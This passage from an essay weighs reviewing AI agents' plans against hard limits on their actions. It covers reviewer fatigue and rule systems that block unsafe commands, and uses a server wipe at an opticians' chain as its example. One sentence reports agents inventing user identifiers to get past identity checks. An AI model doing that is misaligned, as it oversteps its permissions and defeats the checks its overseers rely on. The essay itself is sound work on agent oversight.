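A full review takes effort, so it makes sense to match the depth of review to what the agent can't undo. Bridges and Clark save the full set of guide words for procedures with extreme hazards, and warn that newly trained leaders tend to overwork these reviews. By the same logic, a plan to sort holiday photographs into folders needs only a glance at the goal, while a plan that ends with wiping a server needs all five stages.

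Fatigue is a more serious objection, because a tired reviewer can fill in a whole worksheet without thinking about the entries. Requiring an entry in every slot can make this worse. When one model used the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues to analyse its own design, it listed 248 unsafe actions, and few people would read the last 50 as carefully as the first. The online study by He and colleagues is also discouraging, since its participants distrusted flawed plans no more often than sound ones. But they gave an overall judgement of each plan, and more specific questions might do better. An office could test this by occasionally planting a known flaw in a plan and recording whether the reviewers notice.

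Some engineers make a strong case for limiting what the agent can do and skipping most of the review. A limit works at any hour, applies to plans that nobody has reviewed, and covers the agent's slips as well as its bad plans. In the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, one system of rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, with a delay of milliseconds per rule. Another, which steers the model to a permitted action while it is still writing the command, raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100% and its task completion rate from 66.1% to 70.6%.

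The results are worse when a limit only blocks actions. For example, some of the agents that handled transactions invented user identifiers to get past the identity checks. Each of these figures comes from a single study, and none is a comparison of limits with plan review on the same tasks.

In the opticians' case, a rule that the agent couldn't wipe any server until 30 days after its last use would have done more good than most of the 79 questions. The company could have recovered the lost eye tests and the 300 customers without anyone having read the plan, provided somebody noticed the loss within 30 days. The shops would miss Saturday's eye tests quickly, but many customers have their eyes tested only every two years, so the 300 might not come to light until long after the wipe. The rule also can only stop an action, so it wouldn't have started the backup that nobody had planned. If the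 manager has time for only one precaution, she should choose the delay. If she has another ten minutes, she should use them to consider what she wants and what the plan leaves out.
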